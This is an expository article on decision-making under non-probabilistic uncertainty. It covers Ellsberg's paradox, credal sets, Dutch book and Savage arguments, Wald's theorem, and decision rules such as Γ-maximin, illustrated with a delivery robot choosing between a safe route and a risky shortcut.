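# Non-probabilistic uncertainty and cautious behavior in artificial agents

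## Choosing without a known probability

Non-probabilistic uncertainty is uncertainty that an agent describes without assigning one exact probability to each possible outcome. The agent can be a person, firm or computer program that chooses between actions and ranks their results. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and engineers have developed several ways to describe uncertainty like this since the early twentieth century, and AI researchers now build some of them into software agents. Much of the debate concerns behavior. An agent that doesn't assign exact probabilities may act more cautiously than one that does, but it may also be easier to exploit.

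The standard theory of choice needs the exact probability. Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, an agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and a probability function, which assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

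EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An action with a 0.3 chance of utility 100 and a 0.7 chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 30. A *precise Bayesian* is an agent that holds one probability distribution, revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Someone who draws a card from a standard deck faces *risk*, meaning that the outcome is open but its probability is known. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) contrasts this with an unknown deck, which may have duplicates, missing cards, jokers or several packs mixed together, so that the chance of an ace is also in doubt. Under *deep uncertainty*, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, no one can justify a single probability distribution over the outcomes. Planners often use the term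 more widely. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disputes about which model of the world is right and about how to value the results.

Machine-learning researchers call chance variation "aleatoric" and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) equates epistemic uncertainty with Knightian uncertainty, but the match is not exact, since a Bayesian can assign a probability to something it does not know. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a clearer case of deep uncertainty, in which a software agent repeatedly chooses between two options. At every step, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets one option's chance of success to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Past results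 give the agent no basis for assigning probabilities at the next step, so it can use only the two ranges.

The economist Frank Knight, who gave Knightian uncertainty its name in 1921, distinguished situations by whether objective probabilities exist, but he did not think their absence changed how people act. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that Knight expected people without objective probabilities to form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. He imagined a man betting on an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls, and supposed that the man would have to treat the colors as equally likely.

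### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. Two urns hold 100 balls each. The known urn has exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, while the unknown urn could hold them in any ratio from 0:100 to 100:0. A bet on a color pays $100 if a ball of that color is drawn and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people do not mind which color they bet on. But they prefer to bet on the known urn whether the color is red or black.

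No single probability fits both choices. Let *p* be the bettor's probability of red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when betting on red requires *p* < ½, but preferring it when betting on black requires 1 − *p* < ½, which means *p* > ½. The size of the prize makes no difference, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

Ellsberg's second example needs only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

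| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. The first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and since yellow appears in both, black must be more probable than red.

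Ellsberg gathered his own evidence informally, by putting the questions to colleagues. Many stood by their choices after rethinking them, including Leonard Savage, even though those choices violate his axioms of rational choice. Many would also choose a known urn with 49 winning balls in 100 over the unknown urn. Later experiments partly support Ellsberg. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports that, in a review of 39 experiments, slightly more than half of subjects avoided the unknown probability. The newest test, *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), found only mild aversion on average among 154 people who divided money between assets with known and unknown chances of paying. A model with several probabilities was the better fit for 43 percent of them, and a model with a single probability was the better fit for 45 percent.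 The aversion can also reverse. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer the unknown urn when the known chance of winning is only one in ten, and Machina and Siniscalchi list several experiments with similar results. Most of the language models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

Researchers disagree about why people choose this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) attributes to Al-Najjar and Weinstein the view that bettors suspect a trick, because in ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet often knows something they don't. A Bayesian with precise probabilities could make Ellsberg's choices too if they had that suspicion. Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* tested the idea by ensuring that nobody knew more about the urn than the subject did, and subjects then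 preferred the bet with unknown odds. If that result holds up, much of the ambiguity aversion seen in the laboratory is a defense against better-informed people rather than a response to ignorance alone.

### Credal sets

An agent that will not settle on one probability for the unknown urn can use a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions that it treats as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. Each distribution in the set gives an action an expected value. The smallest of these values is the action's *lower expectation*, and the largest is its *upper expectation*.

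*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) prices Ellsberg's bets in this way. If the agent admits any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown urn, a $100 bet on red has a lower expectation of $40. So does a bet on black, whose probability may also be as low as 0.4. Each bet on the known urn is worth $50, so an agent that pays no more than the lower expectation prefers the known urn for either color, as most people do. Its prices for red and black from the unknown urn add up to $80, whereas a precise Bayesian's must add up to $100.

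Formally, a credal set is closed and convex, which means that it includes its end points and every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures never changes an action's lowest expected value. Mixing *actions*, however, can raise the lowest expected value. An agent free to pick its color can toss a fair coin to decide which color to bet on in the unknown urn, and it then wins with probability ½ whatever the urn contains. This option is unavailable in Ellsberg's questions because they fix the color in advance.

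### The shortcut example

A delivery robot must choose between two routes. The safe route is worth 40 for certain. The shortcut is worth 100 if it is clear and −100 if it is blocked. These numbers are utilities, so they already include any dislike the robot has for gambles with known odds. If *p* is the probability that the shortcut is clear, its expected value is

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100.

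The robot's best estimate of *p* is 0.8, but it cannot rule out anything from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Probability of clear | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 40 |

A precise Bayesian with the estimate 0.8 takes the shortcut, because its expected value is 60 and the safe route's is 40. Over the whole range of probabilities, the shortcut has a lower expectation of 20 and an upper expectation of 80. The safe route's 40 lies between these, and the shortcut is better only when the probability is above 0.7.

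Four methods let the robot work without the single number:

- With *imprecise probabilities*, it keeps every value from 0.6 to 0.9 as a credal set and compares the lower and upper expectations of the routes by one of several decision rules.
- With a *belief function*, it can give 0.6 of its support to "clear" and 0.1 to "blocked", and leave the other 0.3 on "clear or blocked" without dividing it.
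- With a *possibility distribution*, it grades each outcome from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), for instance 1 for "clear" and something lower for "blocked".
- With *info-gap decision theory*, it starts from the estimate 0.8 and computes how wrong that can be before the shortcut misses a stated requirement; if the requirement is 40, the answer is 0.1.

### What counts as cautious

An agent is *cautious* when it gives up expected gain, by some reference estimate, for a better worst case, where the worst case is the lowest expected value across the admissible probabilities. By the estimate of 0.8, a robot that takes the safe route gives up 20 and raises its worst case from 20 to 40. If the best guess were 0.65, the shortcut would be worth only 30, so the same choice would give up nothing and would not count as cautious.

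Ellsberg proposed a rule that allows for degrees of caution. It scores an action by averaging its estimated value and its lowest expected value, weighting the first by the agent's confidence in the estimate, *c*, a number from 0 to 1, and the second by 1 − *c*. The shortcut then scores 60*c* + 20(1 − *c*) = 20 + 40*c*, so the robot takes the shortcut when *c* is above one half and the safe route when it is below. Ellsberg called such an agent conservative and reserved "pessimism" for someone who believes that the bad outcomes are likelier. Kosoy likewise notes that worst-case choice has the same mathematics as a game against an opponent, although the opponent only represents the agent's attitude to unquantifiable uncertainty.

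Risk aversion is a different trait because it also applies to known odds. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last may turn down a bet on a coin known to be fair. To test for the difference, tell the agent that the shortcut is clear on exactly 80 percent of days. A cautious agent will now take it, so one that still refuses has some other reason. Risk aversion also doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices. When a bet has two fixed payoffs, its variance depends only on the overall chance of winning, so doubt about the urn adds no variance as long as the possible mixes average out at half and half. Whelan (2025) uses the law of total variance to argue against the risk-aversion explanation in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*.

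An experiment by Yang and Yao, described by Kuzmics and colleagues, tests the two attitudes against each other. Subjects choose between an urn known to be half white and half red and one whose mix is unknown. Two balls are then drawn from the chosen urn, with the first put back before the second is drawn. A white first ball wins a prize, and a red second ball wins another of equal value. The average winnings are one prize whatever the mix, but they vary most when the mix is even, so anyone who dislikes risk should take the unknown urn. Between 27 and 52 percent of subjects, depending on the treatment, took the known urn instead. They accepted more risk without improving their worst case, so they were neither risk-averse nor cautious in the sense used here.

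Caution can also look like inaction. Ellsberg expected his rule to favor familiar courses over new ones, since people usually know the odds of what they already do. But caution sometimes requires a change of course, as when the robot is already heading down the shortcut and has to turn off. And if the range narrows to 0.75–0.9, the shortcut's lower expectation is 50, which is better than the safe route's value. A robot that stays on the safe route after that accepts a lower expected payoff without gaining any protection.

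### What counts as exploitable

A cautious robot gets something in return for the 20 points it gives up. An agent is *exploitable* when it ends up worse off than it needed to and gets nothing in return, which can happen in three ways.

The agent may make a series of choices that leaves it with less than it could have had for certain. Suppose the robot pays 5 for a permit to use the shortcut, learns nothing new on the way, and then takes the safe route anyway. It ends with 35, when taking the safe route without buying the permit would have guaranteed it 40. If the robot had learned of a landslide after buying the permit, the purchase would not have been a mistake, so a test must specify what the agent learns and when.

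The robot may also give up points to avoid information. For example, it might give up 3 points to avoid hearing a free traffic report. Those points are wasted, because it could have listened and still driven the route it had planned.

Finally, another party may profit from the agent's rule. Suppose an agent holds one ticket on red and one on black from the unknown urn, and prices each at $40, as in Kosoy's example. A trader who buys them one after the other for $41 each pays $82 and collects $100 whichever ball is drawn. This works only if the agent values each ticket separately. If it values them together, they are worth a certain $100, so it refuses the first offer.

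Dembo and colleagues tested how consistently people choose when they don't know the probabilities. They measured the largest share of a budget that a person could be wasting through choices that contradict one another. Only 20 of the 154 subjects had no contradictions. Scores were about the same as in a matching experiment with known probabilities, so not knowing the odds did not by itself make people less consistent.

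Kuzmics and colleagues had subjects bet on either a known urn, with 49 winning balls in 100, or the color of a ball from an unknown urn of green and yellow balls. Subjects would first see two balls drawn from the unknown urn, with replacement, and had to write down beforehand how they would bet after each possible result. Eighteen of 27 subjects chose a plan that another plan beats for every mix of the two colors. The most popular plan was to bet on the known urn whenever the two draws differed, which wins 49 percent of the time in those cases. Betting on whichever color came first would have won exactly half, because green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely in any urn. The loss is at most half a percentage point overall and the sample is small, but the subjects gained nothing in return. An agent that maximized its lowest expected value over all possible mixes would have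 avoided the mistake.

An agent can therefore be cautious, exploitable, both or neither. The robot that buys the permit and then retreats is both, while the one that drives straight to the safe route is only cautious. A precise Bayesian that takes the shortcut at 0.8 is neither in that decision. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each swap, is exploitable without being cautious. Ellsberg denied that his conservative rule amounts to "throwing away utility", and he saw no obvious reason why people who follow it would do worse in the long run than if they obeyed Savage's axioms.

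## The case for a single probability

Defenders of precise Bayesianism argue that an agent that doesn't settle on consistent probabilities exposes itself to avoidable losses. Their oldest argument is about betting.

### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money for one side whatever happens. Suppose the delivery robot will pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the shortcut is clear, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is blocked. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $110. Exactly one ticket wins, so the robot loses $10 either way. If the robot instead prices the second ticket at $10, the bookmaker buys both tickets from it for $90 and collects $100. The robot avoids a sure loss only if its two prices add up to $100.

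The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and gives the general theorem that if prices, written as fractions of the prize, break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability of one or the other of two incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

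The argument assumes that the robot will buy or sell a bet at the same price. A robot that admits every probability of "clear" from 0.6 to 0.9 could pay at most $60 for the first ticket and demand at least $90 to issue one. Its prices for the second ticket would be $10 and $40. Because the two tickets together always pay $100, a bookmaker would lose $30 by selling the robot both for $70 or buying both for $130. So the Dutch book rules out inconsistent prices but not a gap between buying and selling prices. According to the encyclopedia, an agent can also refuse to bet, and the same inconsistent prices would give it a sure gain if someone took the other side.

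### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage's 1954 argument starts from an agent's preferences between acts rather than from bets with a bookmaker. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage asked what conditions rational preferences between acts must meet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out four. *Completeness* means that the agent can rank any two acts, if only as equally good. *Transitivity* means that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. *Continuity* rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. The *sure-thing principle* says that when two acts give the same result in some states, the agent's preference between them must depend only on the states where their results differ.

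If an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits its preferences. Its utility function is also fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent then chooses as if it maximized expected utility, whether or not it does the calculation.

The choices people make in Ellsberg's one-urn example break the sure-thing principle. If a yellow ball is drawn, bets I and II both pay nothing, and bets III and IV both pay $100. If any other color is drawn, I pays the same as III, and II pays the same as IV. Under the principle, anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV, but people commonly choose I and IV.

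A Bayesian sees no reason for the yellow payoff to matter, since it is the same for both bets in a pair. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices can answer that it changes what they know about the odds. Bet II wins on an unknown number of black balls, but bet IV also pays on yellow, so it wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent may care how much it knows about the odds.

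### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied which ways of making decisions are wasteful. A *decision procedure* specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, and it may include a random draw. One procedure *dominates* another if its average result is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. A procedure is *admissible* if no other procedure dominates it.

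Give the robot a sensor that reports correctly whether the shortcut is clear 80 percent of the time. Its average payoffs are then:

| Procedure | Shortcut clear | Shortcut blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe route | 40 | 40 |
| Follow the sensor | 88 | 12 |
| Always take the shortcut | 100 | −100 |
| Do the opposite of what the sensor suggests | 52 | −72 |

Following the sensor dominates doing the opposite. It also dominates ignoring the sensor and tossing a fair coin between the two routes, which averages 70 if the shortcut is clear and −30 if it is blocked. The first three procedures are admissible, and each is best for some prior, where the prior is the probability the robot assigns to "clear" before it reads the sensor. The robot should always take the safe route if its prior is below about 0.37, always take the shortcut if it is above about 0.90, and follow the sensor in between.

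Wald's complete class theorem generalizes this. If there are finitely many states and every expected loss is finite, each admissible procedure is Bayesian, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss under some prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the geometric proof. Each procedure is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the different states. The points form a convex set because the agent can randomize between any two procedures. An admissible procedure lies on the lower edge of this set, so a straight line (or a plane, with more than two states) can pass through its point with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives each state a weight of zero or more. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a prior under which the procedure is best.

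With infinitely many states, the result needs stronger conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that Wald assumed a strong form of continuity and compactness, which roughly means that the states and procedures don't run off to infinity or leave gaps. These conditions fail in a standard statistical problem, using measurements with normally distributed errors to estimate a quantity that could be any real number. The sample average is admissible in this problem, but no prior makes it the Bayesian estimate. It is the limit of Bayesian estimates as the prior gets wider. Other regularity conditions guarantee that every admissible procedure is at least a limit of Bayesian procedures.

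*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that the converse can fail, since a Bayesian procedure can be inadmissible. This can happen when the prior gives some state zero probability, because the agent then ignores how badly it does in that state. With finitely many states, a prior that gives every state positive probability avoids the problem.

Polson and Zantedeschi illustrate the value of such a prior with a forecaster who uses the raw frequency of past successes. After three clear mornings out of three, this forecaster gives "clear" a probability of 1. Under logarithmic scoring, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a single blocked morning brings an infinite penalty. A Bayesian who starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure forecasts 3.5/4 = 0.875 instead. For any true chance strictly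 between 0 and 1, the Bayesian's expected loss is finite, while the other forecaster's is infinite.

Wald's theorem is a strong reason to check any cautious procedure against Bayesian ones, but the agent need not believe the prior that matches its behavior. An agent that chooses by the worst case can also be admissible, often by choosing what a Bayesian would choose under the *least favorable prior*, the one that makes the best achievable result as bad as possible. The theorem also doesn't help with choosing a prior, since always taking the shortcut and never taking it are both admissible.

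### Caution without new mathematics

Without a sensor, the precise Bayesian takes the shortcut if 200*p* − 100 is greater than 40, which means *p* must be above 0.7. The estimate is 0.8, so it takes the shortcut. A designer who wants it to be more careful can change its utilities or its prior.

Suppose that 100, 40 and −100 are amounts of money, and that the robot's utility for an amount *x* is √(*x* + 100). This curve flattens as *x* grows, so a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away. The shortcut now has a utility of 14.14 if clear and 0 if blocked, and the safe route has a utility of 11.83. The robot takes the shortcut only if the probability that it is clear is above 11.83/14.14, or about 0.84, so at 0.8 it takes the safe route.

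Alternatively, keep the original utilities and let the prior include a disaster. The robot gives probability 0.8 to "clear", 0.19 to "blocked" and 0.01 to a bridge collapse worth −3,000. The shortcut's expected value is then

0.8 × 100 − 0.19 × 100 − 0.01 × 3,000 = 31,

and the robot again takes the safe route. A one percent chance is enough to change its mind because the loss is so large.

The two robots would react differently to new information. The one with curved utility would refuse the shortcut even if it knew that the chance of "clear" was exactly 80 percent. The one that fears a collapse would go back to the shortcut once inspections showed that a collapse was unlikely enough. By its own prior, this second robot gives up nothing when it takes the safe route, so it counts as cautious only by a reference estimate that leaves out the collapse.

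A precise Bayesian will also give up some utility to find out more. With the original utilities and a prior of 0.8, following the sensor is worth 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 12 = 72.8. Without the sensor the robot can expect 60, so it would give up as much as 12.8 in utility to use it. Much of what people call caution, such as avoiding ruin and checking before acting, therefore doesn't require a set of probabilities. Ellsberg's choices are an exception, unless the bettor suspects a trick.

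### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism

Economists who defend Ellsberg's choices as rational usually consider a single decision. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that the same preferences lead to absurd behavior when the agent makes several decisions and learns something between them. Their examples use an urn like Ellsberg's second one, so his bets can be used to illustrate their argument. The agent judges each bet by its lowest expected value over all possible mixes of black and yellow, and updates every probability distribution by Bayes' rule.

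The agent can take bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow, or pay $1 for a more flexible ticket, which pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent is told so and chooses whether to win $100 on red or on black. At the start it plans to choose black, which would turn the ticket into bet IV, with its known two-in-three chance of winning. The agent values that at $67, less the $1 fee, and bet III at only $33, so it buys the ticket. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red could be anything from one third to 1, so the probability of black could be zero, and the agent switches to red. Whatever the color of the ball, it ends up $1 poorer than if it had taken bet III at the start.

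An agent that foresees the switch can protect itself by refusing to learn. If it never hears whether the ball is yellow, it will stick with bet IV, so it would pay up to $33 to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed.

The agent could instead hold itself to its original plan, but then money it has already spent affects what it does next. Suppose it can pay $30 to raise the payoff on yellow from $0 to $100. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if not, it bets on red or black. At this price it pays and later bets on black. If the price were $40, it would decline and later bet on red. Yet by the time it chooses a color, the two situations differ only in whether it has already spent $30. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and that people who understood these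 consequences would give up Ellsberg's choices. They don't extend the criticism to theories that let an agent leave some options unranked.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, agrees that the agent that loses $1 for nothing is irrational, but he defends the one that plans around its own later choices. The sure-thing principle, combined with Savage's way of updating, is equivalent to *consequentialism* and *dynamic consistency* together. Consequentialism means that a choice depends only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plan it first thought best. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must give up at least part of one of these properties, and Siniscalchi considers which one to be a matter of taste.

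On his account, the agent refuses information as a way to commit itself to a plan, not because it objects to information. If it could bind itself to any plan, hearing more could never hurt, because it could commit to ignoring what it heard. He offers a variation in which information has value. The agent must bet either on "red or yellow" or on black. Without information, its better option is "red or yellow", worth $33. If it could hear whether the ball is yellow and bind itself in advance, it would plan to bet on black unless the ball was yellow, which amounts to bet IV and is worth $67. Because it can't bind itself, it will bet on "red or yellow" even when it hears that the ball isn't yellow, so its plan is still worth only $33.

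Siniscalchi shows that an agent like this can be consistent by its own standards, but it loses the roughly $33 that the information could have added. A precise Bayesian never faces this trade-off. That loss is a more useful test than embarrassment for a software agent, whose designer may be able to commit it to a plan.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed with the critics that existing theories had failed to justify Ellsberg's choices, but argued that a rational agent should aim for robust choices and may break the usual consistency conditions to make them. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modelling* (2009) objected that many of the critics' arguments don't apply to newer models of ambiguity.

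### Thin evidence and missing models

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable in the first place. This matters most when the agent has little evidence. Suppose the robot has seen the shortcut clear on three days out of four. A Bayesian robot that starts with one imaginary clear day and one imaginary blocked day puts the chance of "clear" at 4/6, or 0.67, and takes the safe route. One that starts with eight clear days and two blocked ones puts it at 11/14, or 0.79, and takes the shortcut. One that starts with half a day of each puts it at exactly 0.7 and is indifferent. With only four days of data, the choice depends on the prior. After 75 clear days in 100, all three robots take the shortcut.

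No prior is neutral about everything. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) argue that a Bayesian who gives each of 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias a 0.5 probability of heads must be almost certain of getting about 500 heads. That is true only if the Bayesian treats the tosses as independent, and such a Bayesian would learn nothing about later tosses from earlier ones. A flat prior over the coin's bias also gives each toss a 0.5 probability of heads, but it makes every total from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. The probability of between 450 and 550 heads is above 99 percent if the tosses are treated as independent and about 10 percent under the flat prior. An agent that knows nothing about the coin still has to pick a prior, and any prior commits it to a definite opinion about the total.

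A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. With the flat prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both before any tosses and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. After the 1,000 tosses, the Bayesian's distribution over the coin's bias is much narrower, and a few more tosses will barely change it. But if the Bayesian has to make one bet with no chance to learn more, it bets the same way in both cases.

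More data won't help if the truth is missing from the agent's models. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the shortcut is clear on 75 percent of days or on 90 percent. The true figure is 65 percent. The shortcut looks better under either hypothesis, so the robot always takes it and averages 30 per trip, when the safe route would have given it 40. With more data, the robot becomes nearly certain of 75 percent, the closer of its two hypotheses. Bayes' rule can't correct the mistake, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

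A prior spread over every value from 0 to 1 would fix this example, but it wouldn't be enough if the chance of a blockage changed from day to day in a way the robot had not allowed for. This is one reason some researchers build learning agents that plan for the worst case. Wald's theorem doesn't protect the robot either. Duanmu and Roy's definition of dominance compares procedures only in the states on the agent's list, and always taking the shortcut is the best procedure in both states on this robot's list.

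## Imprecise probabilities

After four days of data, three Bayesian robots with different priors put the chance of a clear shortcut at 0.67, 0.7 and 0.79. An agent with *imprecise probabilities* can keep a set of distributions, called a credal set, that includes all three robots' distributions. It updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and judges each action by the resulting range of expected values. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley, two of the main advocates of this approach, held that an agent's beliefs should be no more exact than its evidence.

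### Matching belief to evidence

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who assigns a probability of 0.75 to the global mean surface temperature having risen by more than four degrees by 2080 would struggle to explain why the number isn't 0.7497. Walley thought that when information is scarce, no amount of reasoning will reveal a most probable hypothesis or a uniquely reasonable action. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley draws the same conclusion about climate policy, where he expects rationality to rule out some options but not always to leave only one.

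Levi separated two reasons for using a range of probabilities. An agent may have an exact degree of belief that it can't measure or report exactly, or it may have no exact degree of belief at all. Levi was interested in the second case, and only that case can justify Ellsberg's choices. A bettor with an exact but hidden probability would make choices that fit a single distribution, but no single distribution fits Ellsberg's choices.

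Having no ranking is also different from being indifferent. A precise Bayesian who puts the chance of "clear" at exactly 0.7 values both routes at 40, so raising the safe route's value to 41 makes the Bayesian prefer it. A robot that allows any probability from 0.6 to 0.9 can still be unable to rank the routes after the same change, because the shortcut's expected value could be anywhere from 20 to 80.

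Sometimes a range of probabilities follows directly from the data. Suppose the shortcut is clear only when a bridge and a tunnel are both open, and each is open on 80 percent of days. The robot doesn't know whether they tend to close on the same days. If they always do, the shortcut is clear 80 percent of the time, and if they never do, it is clear 60 percent of the time. In general, the probability that X and Y are both true is at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y). To get a single number, the robot must assume how the closures are related. If it assumes they are independent, the probability is 64 percent and the safe route is better, but it has no data to support that assumption.

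Some philosophers reject the argument from evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports an exact degree of belief, and that real agents may fail to reach it only because their computing power is limited. Others say that an agent may adopt any exact degree of belief that is consistent with its evidence. On that view, the three Bayesian robots are all reasonable, and their disagreement doesn't need to be resolved.

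### Buying and selling prices

Walley's theory starts from the prices of bets rather than from a set of distributions. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built on Smith's work.

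A *gamble* is a payoff that depends on the state of the world. An agent's *lower prevision* for a gamble *f*, written L(*f*), is the highest price it will pay for *f*. Its *upper prevision*, U(*f*), is the lowest price at which it will sell *f*. (Strictly, these are limits, since the agent need not trade at exactly that price.) The shortcut is a gamble that pays 100 or −100, and a robot that admits probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9 has a lower prevision of 20 for it and an upper prevision of 80. Between those prices it is committed neither to buying nor to selling. Selling a gamble amounts to buying its negative, so

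U(*f*) = −L(−*f*),

and a theory of buying prices covers selling prices too.

The prices must meet two conditions. The weaker one is *avoiding sure loss*, which rules out Dutch books such as the one in which the robot pays $110 for two tickets that together return $100. Formally, an agent incurs a sure loss if there are gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ for which

L(*f*₁) + … + L(*f*ₙ) > max(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ).

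The stronger condition is *coherence*, which requires the agent to take account of what its own prices imply. Suppose the robot will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the shortcut is clear, but only 10 for the shortcut itself. These prices don't expose it to a certain loss, but the shortcut has the same payoffs as 200 of those tickets minus a fixed 100. The robot should therefore be willing to pay 200 × 0.60 − 100 = 20 for the shortcut, so its price of 10 is incoherent. It can fix this by raising the price to 20, a correction Walley called *natural extension*.

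If an agent has a price for every gamble, Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives three axioms that together amount to coherence:

- L(*f*) is at least the lowest payoff of *f*.
- L(*f* + *g*) is at least L(*f*) + L(*g*).
- L(λ*f*) = λL(*f*) for any positive number λ.

For a precise Bayesian, the second axiom holds with equality. The robot values the tickets on "clear" and "blocked" at 0.60 and 0.10 separately but at 1 together, because each ticket pays out when the other doesn't.

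Coherent lower previsions and credal sets carry the same information. An agent with a credal set can price each gamble at its lowest expected value across the set, and these prices are always coherent. An agent with coherent prices can collect every probability distribution under which each gamble's expected value is at least its price. The lowest expected values across this set are the original prices. If the prices incur a sure loss, the set is empty. In the Dutch book, the robot's prices of $80 for "clear" and $30 for "blocked" would require the probability of "clear" to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.7.

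Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that the theory covers both precise Bayesian beliefs, represented by a set with one distribution, and complete ignorance, represented by the set of all distributions. With finitely many states and prices, a computer can find the lower prevision of any other gamble by solving a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

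With more than two outcomes, the upper and lower probabilities of single outcomes no longer determine the credal set. Wheeler describes two credal sets for a soup can that may land on its top, bottom or side. Both give the same bounds for each outcome, including 0.25 to 0.60 for the side and 0.15 to 0.50 for one of the ends. A bet that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands on that end has an upper prevision of 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other. The difference arises because the smaller set excludes the distribution that combines 0.60 for the side with 0.15 for the end. An agent that stored only the bounds could not distinguish the two sets.

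Coherence places no limit on the gap between buying and selling prices. A robot that pays at most 0.01 for the ticket on "clear" and demands 0.99 to sell it is coherent. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that such prices don't show what an agent believes, since it may be holding out for a good deal. Mark Kaplan objects to demanding a single price, because an agent forced to name a number may say 0.8 without having any reason to choose it.

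### Choosing with a credal set

To choose an option, an agent needs a decision rule as well as a credal set. In the table below, *K* is the credal set, Eₚ(*a*) is the expected value of option *a* under distribution *p*, L(*a*) and U(*a*) are its lowest and highest expected values across *K*, and *w* is a weight from 0 to 1. The results are for the shortcut example, where the probability of "clear" is between 0.6 and 0.9.

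| Rule | The agent may choose *a* if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | L(*a*) is the largest | Safe route (40 against 20) |
| Γ-maximax | U(*a*) is the largest | Shortcut (80 against 40) |
| Hurwicz | *w*L(*a*) + (1 − *w*)U(*a*) is the largest | Shortcut if *w* is below 2/3 |
| Interval dominance | no option *b* has L(*b*) > U(*a*) | Either route |
| Maximality | no option *b* has L(*b* − *a*) > 0 | Either route |
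| E-admissibility | some *p* in *K* has Eₚ(*a*) ≥ Eₚ(*b*) for every *b* | Either route |
| Minimax regret | the maximum over *p* of [best Eₚ(*b*) − Eₚ(*a*)] is the smallest | Shortcut (20 against 40) |

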